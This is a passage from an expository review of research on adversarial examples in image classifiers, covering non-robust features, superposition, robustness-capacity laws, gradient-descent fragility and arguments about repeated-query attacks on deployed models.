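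Using the filter as a defence takes a lot of compute, however, because someone has to train a robust network first. The new network also has less than a third of the robust network's accuracy at the larger perturbation budget. Networks of other designs gave the same results, which suggests that the filtered images don't just encode the robust network's weights.

### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and chose a wrong target class for each training image. They perturbed each image, within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, until the network assigned it to the target class. Then they labelled each perturbed image with its target class and trained a new network on these images.

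In one version, they picked the target class at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". They tested the new networks on unmodified photographs with correct labels, where guessing would score 10%. The network trained with random targets scored 63.3%, and the one trained with fixed targets 43.7%.

Both training sets look mislabelled to a person. In the set with fixed targets, the labels follow a consistent false rule, that anything that looks like a dog is a frog. The new network still recognised many real frogs, although every training image labelled "frog" was a picture of a dog. If it had followed the false rule, it would have got every test image wrong, but its answers matched the rule on only 16.2% of them.

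The second network could only learn to recognise frogs if the perturbations contained something that real frog pictures also contain. The result surprised people because many researchers had thought that adversarial perturbations exploited flaws peculiar to one trained network. If that were all they did, training a second network on them would not help it classify clean photographs.

When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and followed the false rule 65.5% of the time. They expected this because a robust network does not use the features that the perturbations would otherwise have carried.

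They also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, and scored 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. These figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups are dogs. Unless the test set had equal numbers from each group, answering "dog" every time would score about 58%.

Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) found a weakness in the version with random targets. If a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but perturbing an image towards "cat" raises the feature slightly and so restores a weak correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the original test set. Part of the 63.3% may therefore come from robust features. With fixed targets, his classifier scored only 6.81%, below chance,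 because the robust features there point strongly to the wrong class. The 43.7% obtained with fixed targets is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, although it is lower.

Another objection was that the second network simply copies the first one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the second network learns the first one's features, which is the mechanism they propose, and argue that it could classify clean photographs with those features only if they were useful.

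### Why attacks transfer

Under the features account, attacks transfer because two networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features makes both misclassify the input. The linear explanation also relies on networks having similar weights. The features account attributes that similarity to the same patterns predicting the label in both training sets.

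Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the relabelled images with fixed targets. The designs that scored higher on the clean test set after this training were also fooled more often, when trained ordinarily, by adversarial examples made for the original network. Five designs are a small sample, but the results were consistent with the account and could have contradicted it.

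*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, also concludes that these features are not products of overfitting. It suggests that we may miss them because our eyes are not sharp enough, or because we cannot take in fine patterns spread over a whole image.

Whether a feature counts as non-robust also depends on how one measures a small change. Ilyas and colleagues show this with two classes drawn from bell curves that have means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier has the weights

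$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

so it gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. Suppose the first of two inputs has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. The classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but a perturbation of length 0.125 is enough to flip its answer at the centre of either class. A classifier that used only the first input would need a perturbation of length 1, but would be right only 84% of the time.

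A change of 0.125 is large compared with the second input's standard deviation, and small only in the Euclidean distance that limits the attacker. Ilyas's group proved that, in this setting, adversarial training acts as if the data varied more in every direction than it really does. The added variation matters most in directions where the data varies little, so the classifier relies on those directions less.

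### Adversarial examples with no useful feature

The title of the paper led many readers to conclude that adversarial examples are never flaws in the network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that are. He trained one target network on CIFAR-10 and ten others of the same design from different random starting weights. He then looked for a perturbation that makes the target network $f$ output a chosen wrong class $t$ while the other ten networks $f_i$ still output the correct class $y$:

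$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,t) \;+\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i(x+\delta),\,y)$$

He tested for transfer on a new network that had not been used in the search. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Relabelled training: correct class | Relabelled training: false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
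| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fool the target network almost every time but rarely fool other networks, and a network trained on them learns the false rule. They exploit something specific to the target network's weights. The second term in his formula also strengthens the signs of the correct class, which may be part of why a new network learns nothing about the wrong one. Even so, the target network makes mistakes that other networks trained on the same data do not.

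The rows for ordinary PGD also limit the original result, because they show that the preference for non-robust features depends on the kind of attack. With the $L_\infty$ attack, the new network followed the false rule more often than it gave the correct class. Nakkiran's $L_2$ budget was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so his $L_2$ figures are not directly comparable with theirs.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples like Nakkiran's exist, and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They claim that useful non-robust features cause part of the weakness, so fixing the flaws in a model would not remove all of it. They also say the experiment supports their view, because the examples that failed to transfer also taught a new network nothing useful, as their account of transfer predicts.

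The distinction matters for updating a deployed model. Nakkiran's new network is in effect the target network retrained from scratch on the same data. About 99% of the attacks that exploited a flaw in the old weights failed on the new network, but attacks made with ordinary PGD still succeeded 52% to 82% of the time. An attacker with access to the new weights could also build new adversarial examples of either kind.

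Nakkiran then built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little random noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier can distinguish the two under any perturbation of up to 0.9. Yet when he trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 could change its prediction on almost every test image.

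The network was robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile later, when it learned the wrong labels, because its output then had to change sharply between nearly identical images. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) likewise found on MNIST that when networks fitted all their training labels, those trained with more wrong labels made more errors under attack. This would matter for a system that learns from its users, because their feedback is bound to contain mistakes.

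Nakkiran also points out that the relabelling experiment implies a poisoning attack, in which an attacker keeps the correct labels but perturbs every training image towards the next class. By the same reasoning, a network trained on these images should shift its answers by one class on 43.7% of clean test images, such as calling cats birds. Someone checking the training set would see normal pictures with correct labels.

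### How much data robust learning needs

Too few examples can be a problem even when every label is correct, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their model, each example is a list of $n$ numbers. The average example of one class is a vector $\theta$ whose entries are about 1 in size, and the average of the other class is $-\theta$. Each number carries random noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $n^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions it is mostly noise. A single labelled example is still enough to learn a classifier that is 99% accurate, because the small signals add up across all $n$ numbers while the noise largely cancels.

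A rough calculation shows why robustness needs more. Multiply each of $k$ training examples by its label, average them, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is then about right except for noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. A clean example of the positive class gets a score of about $n$. An attacker who can change every number by $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about $\varepsilon n \sigma/\sqrt{k}$ while noise dominates. The classifier withstands the attack only if this is smaller than $n$, which requires

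$$k \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\propto\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{n}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging works with about this many examples and that no method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n}/\log n$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of nearly one half under attack, about the same as always giving the same answer. For a fixed budget, the gap between ordinary and robust learning therefore grows with the square root of the dimension.

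The gap also depends on the type of data. Schmidt's group analysed a second model in which every input value is +1 or −1, much as most pixels in MNIST are black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes a small perturbation, so a classifier that does this first can be robust after one example. The group suggests that this is why defences work so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

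On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images, although it got about 87% of the unaltered test images right. Its resistance to attacks only partly carried over to new images. More training data, much of it synthetic, has since helped to raise accuracy on test images under attack.

Ilyas and colleagues think the result follows from their account. A robust learner discards the non-robust features, so it gets less information from each example and needs more examples.

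The extra examples do not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary error on clean inputs and a measure of how often a perturbation changes the model's answer. Measuring the second part requires no labels, because it only involves comparing the model's answers with each other. Adding unlabelled images to adversarial training in this way improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

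This is one of the more promising results for continual learning, because a deployed model constantly receives unlabelled inputs. But whether extra data helps depends on how the model trains on it. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, plain averaging produces a robust classifier once it has enough examples. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, ordinary training produces a fragile classifier however many examples it gets, and only adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature. Image classifiers so far look more like the second case, since ordinary training on more than a million ImageNet photographs still leaves them with almost no robustness to small perturbations.

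Both models are much simpler than photographs, and *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) warns against generalising from such cases. On bell-curve data, a linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy on clean inputs even when the attacker perturbs the training examples so strongly that almost all are in effect mislabelled, but nothing similar happens with CIFAR-10.

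### What counts as a non-robust feature

The experiments have held up better than the formal definition of a non-robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, mixed a useful, robust feature with a useless one that is easy to perturb. The mixture still predicts the label, and an attacker can reverse its prediction by changing the useless part, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though its only predictive part is robust. Nakkiran objects more broadly that for any robust feature, one can write down a fragile one that takes the same values on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features under this definition.

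Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such mixtures but argue that the relabelling experiment rules them out. Perturbing a mixture would change only its useless part and leave the predictive part paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on the relabelled images could not do well on clean photographs.

Goh also looked for non-robust features in a linear classifier that separates trucks from frogs. He found none that was both useful and non-robust among the main directions in which the images vary. Fine-grained patterns were non-robust but predicted little. He could build a useful, non-robust feature by adding up many of them, as in the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues.

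Recent work has kept the idea of non-robust features but uses it to explain less. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the idea to medical images and adapts the definition to more than two classes. In its definition, a feature for one class is non-robust if a small perturbation makes it indicate another class. On a dataset of organ images, the pixels that most influenced a robust network followed the anatomy more closely than those that most influenced an ordinary one.

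*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that do not directly use non-robust features, and argues that the original theory does not cover them. Separating these from the examples that do use such features would let researchers study how much of a network's weakness comes from its data, which neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Nakkiran measured.

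Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, interpret the relabelling experiment differently. They suggest that a new network learns something useful from the perturbations because the perturbations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another inside the first network.

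## The view that limited capacity and gradient training cause it

Gorton and Lewis attribute the interference to limited capacity, since a network stores more features than it has room for. Other researchers argue that networks have too few parameters to fit their training data smoothly, or that gradient descent produces fragile weights even when robust ones exist. If any of these explanations is right, a model that kept learning at the same size and by the same method would probably remain brittle.

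### Many features in few dimensions

Researchers who study what happens inside networks often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations (the outputs of its units). If feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and is present with strength $a_i$, the activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Later layers can read off feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto its direction:

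$$v_j^\top h \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The first term is the correct reading, and the sum is interference from the other features. The interference is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, which is possible when there are at least as many dimensions as features. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition does little harm as long as only a few features are present at a time.

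Suppose a layer with 20 dimensions stores 100 features. Even if the directions spread out as evenly as possible, a typical pair overlaps by about 0.2, positively or negatively. One other feature at full strength, 1, therefore changes the target feature's reading by about 0.2, which a threshold of 0.3 is enough to suppress. But an attacker can change all 99 other features by about 0.05 each, raising those that overlap positively with the target and lowering those that overlap negatively. This adds 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, to the target's reading, so the target seems fully present when it is absent. The combined change has a Euclidean length of only about 0.5, and a change of the same length to the target feature alone would raise its reading by just 0.5.

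The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with pixels and weights instead of features and overlaps. In a deep network, the attacker can exploit overlaps in later layers too, because false activations in one layer are part of the input to the next.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, first linked superposition to adversarial examples. In the paper's small artificial networks, vulnerability to these examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains.

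### Gorton and Lewis's experiments

Gorton and Lewis used similar small networks. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, which are the features. The network compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

There are no labels, so an attack's success is measured by how much it raises the reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through density, the probability that a feature is present in an input. When every feature is always present, overlapping features constantly interfere, so superposition does little to lower the error. As features become rarer, the network stores more of them in overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with densities from 1 down to 0.1. To count features per dimension, they summed the squares of all the weights in $W$ and divided by the number of hidden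 units, which works because a stored feature has a weight vector of length about 1.

The main attack adds a little noise and takes one gradient step, with an $L_2$ budget of 10% of the average input length. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under an attack calculated directly from the weights. Under the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where networks stored pairs of features as opposite directions.

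Changing the density also changes the test inputs, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should make a network look more robust, since fewer of its ReLUs are switched on, so the distortion would make the effect they found look smaller.

They then tested the reverse direction by training networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given density, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, it roughly halved the mean interference between different features. Many of the adversarially trained networks were also more robust than expected from their features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

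Gorton and Lewis also studied a real network, ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier trained on ImageNet. Its true features are unknown, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gorton and Lewis expect superposition to make this harder, because there are more features to list and they are more difficult to separate. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions that other researchers had adversarially trained at three perturbation budgets. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on the more robust networks.

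Attacked images also activated more dictionary features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step attack. The increase under PGD would be expected if attacks work by combining many slight overlaps.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot control the amount of superposition in ResNet18. They can show that changing a real network's robustness changes the error in reconstructing its activations, which they use as a proxy for superposition, but not that reducing superposition would make the network robust, or how much of its brittleness superposition causes. They could think of nothing besides less superposition that would lower the reconstruction error. But adversarial training might also make the activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much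 the features overlap.

### Later tests

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on classifiers. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The experimenters can therefore recompute the correct answer after an attack and count only real mistakes. A linear network compresses the input with weights $W_e$ into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and reads each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. For an $L_2$ budget, the perturbation that most raises class $t$ relative to class $s$ is

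$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction), compared with about 0 for random perturbations. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, a thousand attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

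The same task suggests why some attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to appear together in a fixed cycle, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The results on photographs are less favourable. Stevinson and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer inserted before the output. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the eight classes not involved in it, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Going from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy under an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255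 only rose from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose much more, so the proportion of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

In this classifier, overlap in the final layer affects what an attack looks like far more than whether it succeeds. Earlier layers may also have superposition, which the experiment did not control. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but say they have not shown that it is necessary.

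Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found more direct evidence against the hypothesis. They also use sparse autoencoders, but measure how evenly a layer's activity is divided among the dictionary features. If feature $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

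Four features with equal shares of the activity count as four. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition. In toy models where the true amount is known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

If superposition causes the weakness, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this with several network designs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. Adversarial training reduced the effective number of features on complex tasks or in networks with little capacity, but on simple tasks with plenty of capacity it could increase the number while making the network more robust.

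Both of Gorton and Lewis's experiments look like cases of scarce capacity, since one represents 100 features with 20 units and the other uses a fairly small network for a thousand classes. The two sets of measurements may therefore both be right, in which case storing fewer features is one way for a network to become robust but not the only one. Gorton and Lewis could still argue that robust networks arrange their features so that overlaps do less harm, but testing this in a real network would require measuring the overlaps.

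In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, independent researcher Elimadi (2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi used the same toy network with 30 strong features, scaled up by a factor of 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to a fifth, to stand for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four densities, while ordinary training dropped none at the two lowest densities.

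The design almost guarantees this result. The attack's budget is 10% of the average input length, which is roughly 1 because the strong features account for most of that length. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attacker can change any weak feature by several times its size. Elimadi also chose densities at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. The experiment shows how discarding non-robust features could reduce superposition, but not that this happens in an image classifier.

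### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Capacity can also mean the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest ratio anywhere between a change in its output and the change in its input. If a score is 1 and the constant is $L$, no perturbation shorter than $1/L$ can bring the score down to zero. For $N$ training examples with $n$ input values each, and a model with $P$ parameters, they prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

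$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{N n}{P}}$$

A network with about as many parameters as training examples can usually fit the data. But when $P = N$, its Lipschitz constant is at least around $\sqrt{n}$, which is 388 for the standard photograph. A smooth fit, with a constant that does not grow with $n$, needs about $Nn$ parameters.

The proof begins with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is $L$. In high dimensions, such a function has nearly the same output for almost all inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The probability that it fits all $N$ examples is at most about $e^{-Nn/L^2}$. A model with $P$ parameters can represent roughly $e^P$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, $P$ must be at least about $Nn/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

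The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the kind of concentration found on high-dimensional spheres, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The labels contain some randomness that no classifier could predict, and the model fits its training examples more closely than this randomness should allow. Stopping training earlier could avoid the conclusion.
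- The parameters are not astronomically large, and small changes to them produce small changes in the function.

A function also needs only one steep place in the input space to have a large Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with a tiny average gradient and still have a large constant. The law therefore doesn't prove that most images lie near a steep place. It also doesn't guarantee that a model with enough parameters will be smooth.

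Bubeck and Sellke make what they call a "highly speculative" comparison between their law and real networks. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If this smaller number, the effective dimension, is between 15 and 150, the law requires about one to ten million parameters. Madry and colleagues found that networks became robust somewhere between 200,000 and three million parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robustness requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks then trained for robustness had at most about a billion. They suggest that ImageNet models might lack robustness simply because nobody has trained a large enough one.

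That estimate assumes an effective dimension only about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. With 14 million images, this would reduce the requirement to about 560 million parameters, which was within the range of existing networks. But they warn that the dimension relevant to the law may be larger than such estimates. Without a reliable figure for the effective dimension, we can't use the law to determine whether today's networks are too small.

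Later work makes weaker assumptions and reaches a weaker conclusion. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general data distributions, a number of parameters proportional to $N$ may be enough for a robust fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises this and other extensions, including one from squared error to common classification losses. One of the general bounds requires the Lipschitz constant to grow only as $N^{1/n}$. For 14 million photographs of standard size, $N^{1/n}$ is about 1.0001, so this bound hardly restricts networks.

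### Fragile solutions from gradient descent

Even a network that is large enough to be robust may not become robust through training. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Many different weights classify all the training examples correctly, and earlier work had shown which of them gradient flow approaches. Apart from overall scale, they satisfy the first-order conditions for a solution of

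$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i$$

This amounts to seeking the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 for its own class. For a linear classifier without a bias term, the solution is also the most robust to $L_2$ perturbations. With a hidden layer, small weights and robustness can conflict.

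Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with $n$ training examples in $n$ dimensions. Example $i$ has the value $\sqrt{n}$ in position $i$ and zero elsewhere, and half of the examples belong to each class. Both networks in the illustration have one hidden unit per example:

- In the robust network, each unit has a negative bias, so it is firmly off for every example but its own. A perturbation shorter than $\sqrt{n}/2$ cannot change any answer.
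- The fragile network has weights half as large and no biases. It gives the training examples the same scores, but every unit is on the verge of switching on for all the other examples. A small step towards the opposite class switches on $n/2$ units at once, and a perturbation of length $2\sqrt{2}$, about 2.8, reverses the answer.

In 10,000 dimensions, the robust network withstands perturbations of length up to 50. But the fragile network has smaller weights, so it is closer to the solutions that gradient flow tends toward.

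The general theorem covers $N$ nearly perpendicular examples of length $\sqrt{n}$, with a reasonable share in each class. For such data, some network withstands perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. But if gradient flow fits the data, it approaches a network in which a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{n/N}$ changes the answer for every training example. This perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, where $y_i = \pm 1$ is the class of example $x_i$, and it is added or subtracted depending on the class under attack. It depends only on the data, so it works for any width and any starting weights, which is another possible reason why attacks transfer between networks.

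The theorem applies only to a limited number of examples (roughly $\sqrt{n}$ if their directions are random), so Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with up to $n^{1.5}$. At least 92% of the examples had scores close to the smallest in the training set, and a single small perturbation changed the answer for all of these. With as many examples as dimensions, widening the hidden layer from 100 to 8,000 units barely changed the size of the perturbation required.

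These results do not yet extend to photographs. They concern shallow networks, $L_2$ attacks and artificial data points in nearly perpendicular directions, and the theorem covers only training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the argument to clustered data, where gradient flow leads to networks that classify new inputs well but are fragile, even though robust networks exist. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies gradient descent on similar data and describes how hidden units tend to learn an average of several clusters, which makes the network less robust than if separate units handled them.

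### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Superposition is compatible with the linear explanation. Stevinson and colleagues accept that near-linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and argue that the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive. Bubeck and Sellke's law is more closely related to the theorem about two spheres, because both rely on concentration of measure, which may not hold for photographs. But on the spheres, robustness depends on the error rate whatever the network's size, while the law limits how smoothly a network of a given size can fit noisy labels.

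This view and the data-based view disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the allowed perturbations, so a fragile feature is fragile in every network that relies on it. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how a network stores the feature, so the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another. Artificial tasks show that both can happen. In Stevinson's task, every input is reliable evidence for its class, and the adversarial examples disappear when the network has enough dimensions. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness applies to every possible classifier, so extra capacity wouldn't remove it.

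The relabelling experiment does not settle which is more common in photographs, because both views can explain its result. Superposition more easily explains Nakkiran's attacks, which fool one network but rarely others, since networks may arrange the same features differently. The filtering experiment favours the data-based view because it changed only the images. A supporter of superposition could reply that the filtered images gave the network fewer features to store, which is close to Elimadi's account.

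Limited capacity and gradient training also compete with each other as explanations. In Vardi and colleagues' example of a fragile network, the hidden units' weight vectors are all perpendicular and there is one unit for each training example, so neither superposition nor a shortage of units can be the cause. If deep networks behave the same way, making them larger won't help unless the training method also changes. The MNIST results that Bubeck and Sellke cite are consistent with this, because the networks that became more robust as they grew had all been adversarially trained.

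## Arguments for and against letting a deployed model keep learning

These explanations all concern the mistakes a network makes near ordinary inputs at one moment. Advocates of continual learning sometimes claim that it would leave fewer such mistakes at any given time, and sometimes only that each adversarial example would stop working soon after someone used it. These claims need different evidence, because a network could have as many adversarial examples on Friday as on Monday even if none of Monday's still worked.

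In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) argues for the claim about short-lived mistakes. He thinks any model that stays fixed after deployment is a "sitting duck", and that defenders will need dynamic models, whose decision function changes during use. He reports no experiments and presents the idea as a direction for research.

### Finding one mistake and repeating it

Measurements of robust accuracy start from randomly chosen test images, but a real attacker can often choose the image and send it repeatedly. Goodfellow's example is the test-set attack, in which the attacker sends unmodified test images until the model gets one wrong, and then sends that image every time. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) had described this attack a year earlier.

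If the model gets a share $r$ of ordinary inputs wrong, the attacker needs $1/r$ attempts on average to find a mistake. Over $m$ queries, the share of wrong answers is then about

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

If a CIFAR-10 classifier has an error rate of 2%, an attacker who submits ordinary images finds a mistake after about 50 of them. If the attacker then resubmits that image for the rest of 10,000 queries, the model gets about 99.5% of the queries wrong. Adversarial training doesn't help against this attack, because it usually leaves the error rate on ordinary images unchanged or raises it.

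Goodfellow calculates that keeping the share of wrong answers down to 5% over 10,000 queries requires an error rate of about one in 10,000. But his formula assumes that the first mistake always comes after the average waiting time. At that error rate, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding a mistake within 10,000 queries, and the expected share of wrong answers is about 37%. Reducing the expected share to 5% requires an error rate about ten times lower, or one in 100,000. Goodfellow already doubts that a classifier could reach one in 10,000 on many tasks, since some inputs are ambiguous even to the best possible classifier.

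The attack is harder if the attacker needs one particular wrong label. Goodfellow roughly estimates the chance of getting that label by dividing the error rate by the number of classes, so an attacker on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, would need about 500 attempts instead of 50. Waiting for a chosen mistake is hopeless in speech recognition, because the output is a whole sentence and there are far too many possible sentences.

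The feasibility of such an attack also depends on how many attempts the attacker can safely make. Suppose an intruder wants to wear patterned glasses to fool the face-recognition system at a secure building, where a guard photographs everyone who arrives. Each failed attempt risks arrest, so the intruder can't try many pairs. But if the same system is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy and test glasses at home. A propagandist trying to fool a detector of faked images can make many more attempts. Even if the detector is right 99% of the time, the propagandist can upload fakes from anonymous accounts until one passes, which takes about a hundred attempts. The propagandist can then spread that fake widely, and the detector's approval makes it more believable.

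### Randomness, memory and moving targets

One possible response is to make the model unpredictable by having it draw its answer at random, with fixed probabilities for each input. If the correct label is not the most probable one for some input, its probability is below one half, so an attacker who keeps sending that input will get a wrong answer more than half the time. Randomness does make such an input harder to find, because a single wrong answer may be luck and the attacker has to estimate how often each candidate succeeds. But Goodfellow concludes that randomness alone cannot bring the long-run error rate below 50% unless the model has no such inputs.

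Randomness in a model's predictions helps an attacker who needs only one success, because the attacker can resubmit the same input until the model gets it wrong. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a model labels an input correctly with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it gets $N$ attempts in a row right with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.99$, an attacker who sends the input 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one error.

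Lucas and colleagues compared two versions of randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. This defence classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. One version drew new noise for every query, and the other reused the same noise. As the attacker repeated each input, the accuracy of the random version fell below that of the fixed one, which stayed constant. Repeating inputs should also help an attacker against a model whose weights change for reasons unrelated to the attack, because an input that failed before an update may succeed after it.

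Goodfellow's own proposal, the "memorization defense", stores every input it receives and refuses to classify any input it has seen before. An attacker therefore has to keep finding new mistakes, and succeeds only at the model's ordinary error rate. Over 10,000 queries at an error rate of 2%, that is about 200 wrong answers, compared with 9,951 without the defense. A spam filter can refuse to classify a message because it can treat refused messages as spam. If refusing is not an option, the model can return a random label for repeated inputs, which limits an attacker who wants one particular label to one success in ten on CIFAR-10.

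Goodfellow offers this defence, which rejects repeated inputs, only to show that a changing system can do something that no fixed model can. It has obvious weaknesses. If two people receive the same legitimate email and both submit it to the filter, the second copy will be rejected. An attacker can add a little noise to make each input different, so the defender must also reject near matches. The defence also never learns the correct label. It doesn't require any change to the network's weights, since ordinary software can keep a list of past inputs and block repeats before they reach a frozen model.

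The defence fails completely in the white-box setting. An attacker who has a copy of the model can find 10,000 different images that it misclassifies offline, then send each one once, so the model gets 100% of them wrong. If the attacker uses ordinary images and the model's error rate is 2%, they would need to screen about 500,000. Gradient attacks greatly reduce this work against an undefended network, because they can make it misclassify almost any image. Goodfellow hopes that a better dynamic model would change so unpredictably that an attacker's copy would soon be out of date.

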